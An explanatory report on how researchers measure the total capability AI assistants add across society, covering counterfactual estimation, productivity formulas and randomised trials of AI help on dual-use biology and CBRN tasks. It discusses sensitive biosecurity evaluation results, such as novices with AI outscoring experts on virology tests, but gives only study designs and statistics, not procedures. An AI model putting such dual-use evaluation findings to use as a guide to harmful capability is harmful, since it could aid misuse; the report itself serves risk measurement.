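# Measuring the total capability AI adds across society when no single use reveals it

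## What is diffuse uplift, and why does no single use reveal it?

Uplift is the difference between what a person or group can do with access to artificial intelligence (AI) and what they can do without it. Diffuse uplift is uplift spread over so many small uses that no single one shows it. It comes mostly from general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answer questions, translate, write computer code and increasingly carry out tasks for their users. These assistants are built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text. Much of what people ask of them is mundane, and whether that help adds up to a society that can do noticeably more is an open question. Such an increase could also be worrying, because many of the skills involved are dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Someone who gets better at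 writing persuasive letters can use them to raise money for a hospital or to commit fraud.

Most research on uplift so far looks at individuals doing set tasks. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run human uplift studies, which measure how far AI access changes people's performance compared with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Paskov and colleagues call the name a misnomer, since some of the studies find no gain, and uplift can also be negative. Researchers disagree about what should count as a gain in capability, but they all need some version of the comparison with a counterfactual.

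Nobody can observe uplift directly, because no one can watch the same people at the same moment both with and without AI. Collins, in *Randomised trials*, describes this limit as the basic problem of working out the causes of anything. J-PAL, a research network that tests social programmes, gives an example in its *Introduction to randomized evaluations*. To learn what an identification card did for Indonesian households entitled to subsidised rice, researchers would ideally hand out the cards, record how much rice each household got, then go back in time and watch the same households without cards. For AI, that would mean rerunning somebody's working week with the assistant switched off. Researchers can only approximate that second week, so every figure for uplift is an estimate and is only as good as the approximation.

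### Visible misuse and ordinary help

Some uses of AI stand out. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, drew on a workshop with investigators who track abuses of AI. They had seen influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) use AI to make fake accounts, profile pictures and websites. Fraudsters had reportedly used it to impersonate people. If a provider catches one person seeking help with an attack, there is a suspect, a transcript and perhaps an intended victim, and an investigator can at least ask what the assistant contributed.

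Uplift is diffuse when, for example, a million people each get slightly better at translating letters, planning projects or debugging code. A debugging session can look the same whether the code runs a school timetable or a scam. The person might also have found the fault without AI twenty minutes later, using a search engine or asking a colleague. In that case the uplift was twenty minutes, but the transcript doesn't show it because the slower search never took place. Watching the person for a month doesn't help much either, because a gain that small is lost in the normal variation between good days and bad days.

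AI companies' product announcements give a fair idea of how small each use is. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes personal agents that spot an unexpected rise in an internet bill, rearrange volunteers' shifts when two clash, or help build a website for a side business. None of these tasks would interest an investigator, and any effect they have on what a society can do would come from repetition.

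### The scale of use

Many people use AI repeatedly. According to CTV News, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced at the end of July that it had passed one billion active users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from 29 September, reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Eastmoney's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026) reports that the company gave the same number at a briefing on 2 December, along with more than 100 million paying subscribers.

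Heavier use is much less common. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted just over 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and its programming agent Codex in September, about 3% of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users. It also reports that 2.5 million businesses use the company's products.

The 1.2 billion figure may count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a September 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics, which says that OpenAI counts logged-in users by account and everyone else by cookies, the small files a website leaves in a browser. A person with two accounts is counted twice, and so may be a person who clears their cookies and comes back. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and Radar Digital found no reliable public estimate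 of how many distinct people the figure represents. On the other hand, the figure leaves out everyone who uses only a competitor's assistant. I would treat it as good evidence for the order of magnitude and little more.

With that many users, trivial effects can add up to a large one. Suppose each of 1.2 billion people saved five minutes a week. The total would be 100 million hours, or the working week of 2.5 million full-time employees. No single user would notice the saving, but the total would be the size of a large industry. The five minutes is an invented figure, however, and the real one can't be worked out from the number of users.

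Companies sometimes write as if user counts could reveal diffuse uplift. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported in February that weekly Codex users had more than tripled since the start of the year, to 1.6 million, and that more people were now shipping software "that once required a full engineering team". The second statement is a claim of diffuse uplift, and it may well be true. But the user count only supports the claim that more people are using the tool. What they would have needed without it is a counterfactual, which requires different evidence.

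### From use to consequence

To get from the number of AI users to a claim about society, researchers need to know how much people use AI and for what, what each use changes for the person, and what then changes in the world. They have a separate instrument for each.

Usage records cover the first link. These are the conversations and activity logs that an AI provider holds, and the counts made from them. OpenAI publishes some counts of adoption, geography and the split between work and other use, but the underlying conversations are private, which limits their use. Trials, in which some people get AI and others don't, cover the second link. Downstream indicators cover the third. These are public statistics or traces that would change if people's capability changed, such as the number of new businesses or the sums lost to fraud.

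Writing in a foreign language shows how the links fit together and why they are hard to connect. A provider could count the conversations in which people polish a letter in a language they write badly. Researchers could give an assistant to half of a group of volunteers and have judges score everyone's letters. Police could publish the losses from fraudulent letters. Suppose the provider's count goes up, the volunteers with AI write better letters, and losses rise too. These results together wouldn't show that AI had increased fraud, because the count doesn't separate fraudsters from other letter-writers, the volunteers were presumably honest, and losses may have risen because more people now bank online. The example also shows the dual-use problem, since an exporter chasing unpaid invoices would have the same kind of conversation as a swindler and get much the same improvement in prose.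 The benefit and the harm are clearly distinct only at the third link, where causes are hardest to untangle.

Lai and colleagues give two reasons for that difficulty. People are adding AI to processes that were already complicated, so when the results change it is hard to trace the change to its source. And most processes, in government and industry as much as in private life, are too poorly understood for anyone to notice a change while it is still emerging. The paper boils the problem down to four questions for any proposed study:

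- Can the researchers reliably detect that someone used AI?
- What baseline will they measure change against?
- Is the system a fairly controlled one, like a hospital or a court, or a sprawling one, like a democracy?
- What else influences the outcome, and how will the study account for it?

A hospital can record when staff use AI for a diagnosis, and it already has the patient's later health on file. But when a patient at home asks a chatbot about a rash, the hospital doesn't know about the conversation, and the chatbot's provider doesn't know what happened to the rash. Lai and colleagues point out that linking such conversations to health outcomes would require AI companies and health services to cooperate, and would raise serious privacy and ethical problems.

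AI's effect on evacuations before a natural disaster is even harder to measure, although it is easy enough to count who left. In past disasters, people stayed because the order never reached them, they didn't understand it, or they couldn't afford to go. Pets and disabled relatives also affected the decision. A researcher would have to account for all these factors to determine what AI-written information added.

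Without a baseline, the visible cases are also less informative than they seem. Authorities tracked losses from online scams before generative AI arrived, so a rise would show up against earlier figures. For influence operations, Lai and colleagues found that the record consists mostly of separate case studies that nobody has made comparable. An investigator can describe one operation in great detail and still not know whether such operations have become more common or whether AI made the difference.

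Very few researchers had tried to find out. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment, and only nine claimed to measure an impact. All nine were one-off experiments or surveys, testing, for example, whether people could tell AI-made content from human work. The review covers one area of concern and stops in 2024, so it isn't evidence of a similar gap in later work or in research on other topics, such as productivity.

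"Diffuse uplift" is a question, not a settled field with agreed methods. Economists bring evidence on work and output, specialists in biosecurity and computer security ask how much AI would help someone who meant harm, and a newer group studies what people do with AI assistants. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews reflect this mix. Six dealt with biology or biological risk, while others covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences. Seven at least partly examined worst-case misuse by an attacker. Three were never expected to be made public, for security or commercial reasons.

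### How researchers estimate an effect

Whatever field they come from, these researchers rely on a few statistical ideas.

The simplest method is a before-and-after comparison. J-PAL teaches it with the example of a remedial tutoring programme for schoolchildren, whose average test score rose from 24.80 to 51.22 over the school year. The tutors added those 26.42 points only if the children would otherwise have learned nothing all year. J-PAL says the method requires the programme to be the only thing that influenced the outcome over the period. Anyone who measures AI's effect by comparing a national statistic from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with today's figure is assuming that only AI influenced it, even though prices, interest rates and the aftermath of a pandemic were also changing over those years.

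A randomised trial gets around this by assigning AI access by chance, so eager or gifted people are as likely to land in one group as in the other. With enough participants, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and researchers can attribute a later difference to the AI. The comparison group shows what would have happened without AI. Its members therefore have to go without AI, and Paskov and colleagues warn that this is becoming difficult to ensure as people use AI in their everyday work.

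Random assignment also leaves some noise in the result, which researchers express with a confidence interval. Suppose people with AI score 6 points higher in a trial, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 14. Roughly, effects inside that range fit the data reasonably well and effects outside it fit less well, provided the study's assumptions hold. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes the method rather than this one interval. Over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals it produces would contain the true effect. They also warn against concluding that there is no effect because the interval includes zero. This interval also includes 12, so the data don't establish whether AI made no difference or a large one.

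Whether a trial can distinguish those depends on its statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. In a small study, even large effects may be "drowned in noise", as Greenland and colleagues put it. The studies in Paskov and colleagues' sample had a median of 110 participants. Split evenly into two groups, and with the usual conventions (80% power and a 5% significance threshold), a trial of that size can detect an effect of about half a standard deviation, which would move a median performer to roughly the 70th percentile. Detecting an effect a tenth as large would require around 12,500 participants, and the largest study in the sample had nearly 5,000.

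So trials are weakest at detecting the kind of effect that makes up diffuse uplift, which is too small to notice in one person but large when a billion people share it. Bigger trials would help with that, but not with the third link. Researchers can assign AI to people, or perhaps to firms and schools, but they cannot assign it to one copy of a country and withhold it from another. J-PAL notes that when a policy covers a whole nation, the sample size is one.

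## What exactly should be added up?

People do different things with AI than they would have done without it, and the previous section's sum of 1.2 billion five-minute savings does not account for this. Someone who can make a chart in two minutes instead of an hour will make more charts, most of which she could have done without. Counting an hour saved on each extra chart would exaggerate what she has gained.

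*Task Substitution and Uplift*, published in May 2026 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sets out three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much AI speeds up the tasks a person would do if AI weren't available. Uplift on new tasks is how much it speeds up the tasks the person chooses once AI is available. Uplift in value is how much more the person's work is worth with AI than without it, allowing for the mix of tasks to differ between the two cases.

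METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so daily output goes from 4 documents and 4 code changes to 4 documents and 8 code changes.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
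|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 4 documents, 4 code changes | 8 | 6 | +33% |
| New: 4 documents, 8 code changes | 12 | 8 | +50% |

To calculate the uplift in value, METR has to assume how much the work is worth. It uses the square root of documents times code changes, so each extra code change adds less value unless the number of documents rises too. The day's value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, or about 41%.

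The other two figures, 33% and 50%, are lower and upper limits on the engineer's gain in value, and 41% lies between them. With AI, she could have kept the old mix and done a third more of everything. She chose a different mix, so it must be worth at least as much, and her gain can't be below 33%. Similar reasoning gives the upper limit. Without AI, she could have produced the new mix at two-thirds the scale, about 2.7 documents and 5.3 code changes in eight hours. She chose four of each instead, so the old mix was worth at least as much as the scaled-down new one, and her gain can't be above 50%.

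The measures differ more when the speed-up is larger. In METR's extreme case, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. For the same engineer on the same day, uplift is then +67% on old tasks, +124% in value and +200% on new tasks, and all three figures are correct.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the ranking under the assumptions that people divide their time to get the most value from it and that doing twice as much of everything doubles the value. Economists have long used the same result to set upper and lower limits on changes in the cost of living, by pricing both the goods people used to buy and the goods they buy now. METR notes that real workers misjudge how much AI helps them, and may use it on a task mainly to learn how to use it. If such effects are large enough, they can reverse the ranking.

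### Work that nobody would have done

The new-task measure is least accurate for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began building apps for his own use once an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Months of work now took minutes, but he had hardly ever built such apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. For tasks like these, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

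Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about AI's effect on their speed and on the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while the medians for three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The respondents were a convenience sample, and METR suspects that even the value figures are too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Still, the reported gain was larger for speed than for value, as the theory predicts.

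Records of finished work have the same problem. METR (2026) also examined 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, a programming agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand, and the estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. For one staff member, METR checked eight pieces of work individually. Without AI, that person wouldn't have done about three and a half of them, which made up roughly 47% of the estimated hours.

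Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed included work that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours unaided. Nobody would have done that work in a day without AI, so Epoch AI treats the estimate as an upper limit on time saved.

Trials could get closer to the old-task measure, because researchers can fix the tasks in advance. But METR (2026) found that developers in its trials increasingly hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI. Uplift in value is the right target for a total meant to describe what a society can do, but it is the hardest of the three to observe.

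### Turning task speed-ups into a total

Suppose AI makes some of a person's tasks β times as fast, and those tasks used to take up a share s of their time. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a standard economic formula for how much the person's total output grows:

output with AI ÷ output without AI = [(1 − s) + s × β^(ε−1)]^(1/(ε−1))

The remaining symbol, ε, is the elasticity of substitution. If the time a task takes falls by 1% relative to other tasks, people do roughly ε% more of it relative to those tasks. At ε = 0, they need tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so the slow tasks limit the gain from speeding up the others. At ε = 1, they keep spending the same share of their time on each task, and the formula reduces to β^s. Above 1, they shift time towards the tasks AI has sped up.

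Cunningham works out the result for a fivefold speed-up on tasks that take 10% of someone's time. The result depends heavily on whether the 10% is measured before or after they start using AI.

| Elasticity (ε) | Output gain if 10% is the share before AI | Output gain if 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

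At an elasticity of 2, people spend much more of their time on a task that has become five times as fast. If they still spend only 10% of their time on it, they must have spent about 2% before, so it was never very important to them. Cunningham compares this to inventing a way to turn lead into gold that cuts the price of gold by 99%. A person who then spends 1% of their income on gold objects would have needed about twice their income to buy everything they now buy at the old prices, but they are far less than twice as well off.

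Researchers disagree about which row of the table to use. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth put the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on how firms have substituted machines for labour. Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up tasks that are substitutes, such as fact checks and literature reviews that he wouldn't otherwise spend time on. Both could be right, because an economy needs lorry drivers however fast its lawyers become, while one person can spend an afternoon on many things other than an extra literature review.

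### An estimate for the whole US economy

The best-known attempt to build a total from ordinary AI use is Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory. They took 100,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and had Claude estimate how long a professional would need for each task without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI reduced the time by around 80%. Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks that make up American occupations. They weighted each task by its share of working time and wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the sample.

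METR restates the sum in a form that fits Cunningham's formula. People regularly use Claude for around 11% of tasks, weighted by wages. An 80% time saving makes those tasks five times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, the gain is 0.11 × ln 5, which METR gives as roughly 17%. (This is a logarithmic gain, equivalent to an ordinary percentage gain of about 19%.) Tamkin and McCrory spread the gain over the ten years they allow for everyone to adopt AI. On that basis, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, roughly doubling its recent rate.

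With the same inputs, the formula gives about 13% if the elasticity is 0.5 and 44% if it is 2. The 11% is itself a reconstruction. In January, Cunningham had taken the same study to cover about 25% of tasks and used a different approximation to get around 20%. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) also estimates about 20% over ten years, by multiplying the share of tasks AI can affect (19.9%), an average productivity boost (175.1%) and labour's share of costs (57%). Multiplying a share by a percentage gain is accurate for small speed-ups, but for large ones it matches Cunningham's formula only if the elasticity is 2. The agreement between these totals is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

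METR's more basic objection concerns what happens inside each O*NET task. One of these tasks covers translating written material of all kinds. Claude may well translate a pasted paragraph five times as fast as a person could, but that doesn't mean AI has made all of translators' old work five times as fast, even if they spend as much of their week on translation as before. They may be translating many more paragraphs that Claude handles well, while a difficult contract takes as long as ever. If people shift enough towards the easy cases, a huge speed-up in the conversations could come with almost no gain in value. People also choose to consult Claude where they expect it to help most, as Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge.

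Tamkin and McCrory list other weaknesses. The conversations don't show the time people spend checking or correcting Claude's work afterward, and earlier trials mostly found smaller savings, ranging from 56% down to below zero. In a test on 1,000 software tasks, Claude's time estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is a respectable result, but the test covered only software tasks, and most work in the economy is of other kinds.

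Anthropic (2026) revisited the estimate in its January *Economic Index* report, multiplying each time saving by Claude's success rate on the task, as judged by Claude. This lowered the estimated gain in annual productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for conversations in the Claude app, and to 1.0 for use through the programming interface (API) that businesses build on. Anthropic also varied the elasticity between tasks within each occupation. Without the correction for success, an elasticity of 0.5 gave a gain of 0.7 to 0.9 points a year, and an elasticity of 1.5 gave 2.2 to 2.6. With both the lower elasticity and the correction, the gain was 0.8 points for the app and 0.6 for the API.

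These are sensible corrections, but they don't answer METR's objection, because Anthropic still assumes one speed-up for everything inside an O*NET task. A footnote in the report also shows that the choice of which tasks to count affects the total more than any of the corrections. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the new sample of a million conversations, and it chose that cut-off because it reproduced the earlier 1.8 points. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. The match therefore doesn't independently confirm the earlier figure, and the total depends heavily on how one treats rare uses, which matter when measuring diffuse uplift.

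### Working backwards from output

Another approach starts from what people produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's output, with a central guess of 2.5 times.

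Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI has helped with nothing else, and that they divide their time sensibly. With an elasticity of 1 between code and other work, output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83 times. Other elasticities barely change the answer:

- At 0.5, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast, researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it, and their output is up 2.75 times.
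- At 2, AI must have made coding 4.8 times as fast, researchers spend 83% of their time on it, and their output is up 2.91 times.

Part of this stability is luck, because the effect of the elasticity happens to cancel out when code output has grown about 7.4-fold. But counting output also has a general advantage over estimating speed. The amount of code people write already reflects how they have rearranged their time, and speed estimates leave this out.

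The assumption about coding time matters much more than the elasticity. Kwa says he is quite unsure of the 50% figure and holds it fixed for simplicity. If coding took less than a third of researchers' time before AI, his basic formula gives less than a doubling.

The bigger doubts are about the code. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, Kwa's estimate drops to between 2.33 and 2.66 times. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an early METR trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 lowers Kwa's range to between 1.84 and 2.08. Some of the new code is also barely useful, and people may write some of it because coding with AI is fun. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, considers a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. If code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it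 has very little value, Rush estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's basic formula then gives about 1.6.

Ryan Greenblatt had guessed at a similar level in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The title refers to a poll of Anthropic's staff, whose median estimate was that they produced 4 times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model. Greenblatt points out that "4x" could mean that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, which is worth much less, or that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is uplift on new tasks. He guessed, with low confidence, that AI was as useful as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast at everything.

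Anthropic is a favourable case for this method because it logs every line of code and its staff share a goal. Even so, informed people with much the same evidence put the gain between about 1.5 and 2.5 times. Most of what people do with AI assistants leaves no comparable record of output, and there is no agreed way to value that output.

### Why an average is the wrong total for dangerous skills

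It makes sense to add up small productivity gains, since ten people who each save six minutes have saved an hour between them. But if a difficult attack takes a certain level of ability, the quantity to add up is the number of people who reach that level. Ten people who each come slightly closer and still fall short add nothing to the danger, while one person who reaches it may add a lot. In an essay that Gizmodo quoted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the fear that AI could raise a disturbed loner without discipline or skill to the level of an expert virologist.

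That number can behave quite differently from the average, as a hypothetical population shows. Suppose skill at some task follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and AI raises everyone's skill by 0.2 standard deviations. The median person moves up to about the 58th percentile of the old distribution, a change few people would notice. A trial would need nearly 800 participants to detect a shift of that size reliably, far more than a typical uplift study has.

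| Threshold, in standard deviations above the old mean | People above it per million, before | After a shift of 0.2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,655 | 211,855 | 34% |
| 2 | 22,750 | 35,930 | 58% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 2,555 | 89% |
| 4 | 32 | 72 | 128% |

At a threshold of 3 standard deviations, the number of capable people nearly doubles, from about 1,350 to 2,555 per million. The proportional increase is larger for rarer skills. If the wish to do harm is unrelated to skill, the number of people who are both willing and able grows by the same proportion as the number who are able.

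The number of people above the threshold depends on who gains, as well as on the average gain. If AI adds 0.4 standard deviations to everyone in the bottom half of the population and nothing to anyone else, the average gain is again 0.2, but no one new passes the threshold of 3. If it instead adds a full standard deviation only to people who were between 2 and 3, the average gain is about 0.02, but the number above the threshold rises from 1,350 to 22,750 per million. A trial that recruits ordinary volunteers and reports their average improvement could miss the second case.

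The near-doubling depends on skill following a bell curve, which it may not. If very high skill is more common than a bell curve implies, the same gain can have a milder effect. Under one such distribution, a power law with an exponent of 2, making everyone 10% more capable puts 21% more people above any high threshold. There is also little reason to expect everyone to gain equally. *Position* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI in organisations, suggests that novices may gain more where AI is reliable, and that experts may gain more where it isn't, because they can catch its mistakes. Novices who improve a lot may still be far below a dangerous level, so it matters which pattern holds near the threshold.

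A single scale also doesn't fully describe skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors gain mostly information and troubleshooting help from AI, and are still limited by their expertise and by the physical work. States and other well-resourced groups are already capable, so they may gain less in relative terms, but a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately by type of user and level of expertise. On this view, a count of people above a threshold should at least be broken down by who they are and what other resources they have.

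In cybersecurity, some researchers estimate the harm itself instead of counting capable people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses uplift as a multiple of the total risk in each of several attack scenarios, using estimates from human experts and from language models standing in for experts. By these estimates, current AI raises the risk in nearly all of the scenarios. Uplift had no clear relationship to the attackers' capability, and the language models predicted that AI tools would hinder some parts of an attack. Total risk is closer to what a government would want to know than average skill is. But these multiples are judgments about AI's effect on risk, which nobody has yet observed.

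## What have randomised trials found about dual-use skills?

Trials replace some of that judgment with observation. The largest public trial in dual-use biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out molecular biology tasks without a teacher. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

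Most participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The comparison group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions. Firewalls blocked AI tools on their computers, and only four of the 76 later reported occasional AI use.

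For each of five tasks, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. The middle three were the core tasks, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers committed in advance to judge the trial by how many participants completed all three, which was the primary endpoint. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

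| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the comparison group completed the core tasks (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

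The main result depends on very few people. Five people in the comparison group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Only about 1% would have done so if success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, so the same few people tended to succeed at everything. If one of those five had been assigned to the AI group instead and still finished, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

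Results on the individual tasks slightly favoured the AI group. The difference came closest to statistical significance in cell culture (P = 0.059), where successful participants in the AI group also finished sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, with success rates of 80% with AI and 63% without (P = 0.025). That comparison is weaker than it looks because participants knew their group when they decided whether to keep attending, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks.

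Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps to see how far people got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then fitted an ordinal regression, which uses the order of the steps instead of recording only success or failure. For each task, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. Another analysis, which pooled all five tasks after the results were in, estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

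These analyses use more of the data and probably give the better picture of what AI did. But 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones, so the steps are far from independent. It is also unclear how much partial progress matters. People who get further without finishing don't add to the number who can do the whole job in eight weeks, although some of them might have finished in twelve.

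The result surprised most of those who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results came out. The median prediction was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The trial rules out a 27% success rate among novices like these, but not the 2.25-fold increase that the median predictions imply, because the confidence interval for the ratio extends to 2.62.

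Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents gave a median of 0.7% when asked to suppose that a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. They evidently expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to raise the risk by a much smaller factor.

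### Larger gains on a computer

A study by Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI.

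Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But that figure is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

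The comparison with experts gives the novices an advantage, however, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The study was also only partly randomised. Researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants who did the programming tasks, but the ten who did the written tests, none of whom had a science background, alternated between working with and without AI on a fixed schedule. The gains are too large for these weaknesses to explain away, but the written results come from only ten people.

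Other written tasks have produced smaller effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), an Amazon study, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. People with a little scientific training wrote plans for fictional attacks, and specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The study counted an effect as confirmed only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and only the effect for radiological threats met both criteria. The paper also cites an earlier RAND exercise with 15 teams, which found no significant difference in the viability of biological attack plans (P = 0.64).

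In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues measured two kinds of help from AI. To measure how much it helps people write a plan from scratch, they compared people who had AI from the start with people who had only a search engine. To measure how much it helps people improve a plan, they had one group plan without AI on the first day and revise with it on the second. Nobody revised without AI, so an improvement on the second day could partly reflect the extra day's work. The second result deserves less trust than the rest of the study because it compares the same group before and after, rather than randomised groups.

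### Why written and hands-on tasks disagree

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than Active Site did. Better models can't explain the difference, because both studies used models from about mid-2025.

One difference is that a model can often finish a written task by itself, while in a laboratory somebody has to carry out the model's instructions, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the result. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, about twice the score of novices with AI, so a participant who copied its answers would have done better. Novices with AI did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, but a few participants had found questions from it posted online in full.

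Hands-on work doesn't fully explain why the trials disagree. In one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key published paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared. The AI group scored 53.4% and the comparison group 58.2%. They suspect that the paper already contained much of the information AI would otherwise have found.

Many researchers explained the Active Site result by tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. Some evidence from the trial supports this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching it. Between weeks two and eight, AI users came to see AI as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

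Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another explanation. In the DNA task, people had to work out on a computer which pieces to join, and how, before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so most appeared to have failed during the laboratory work.

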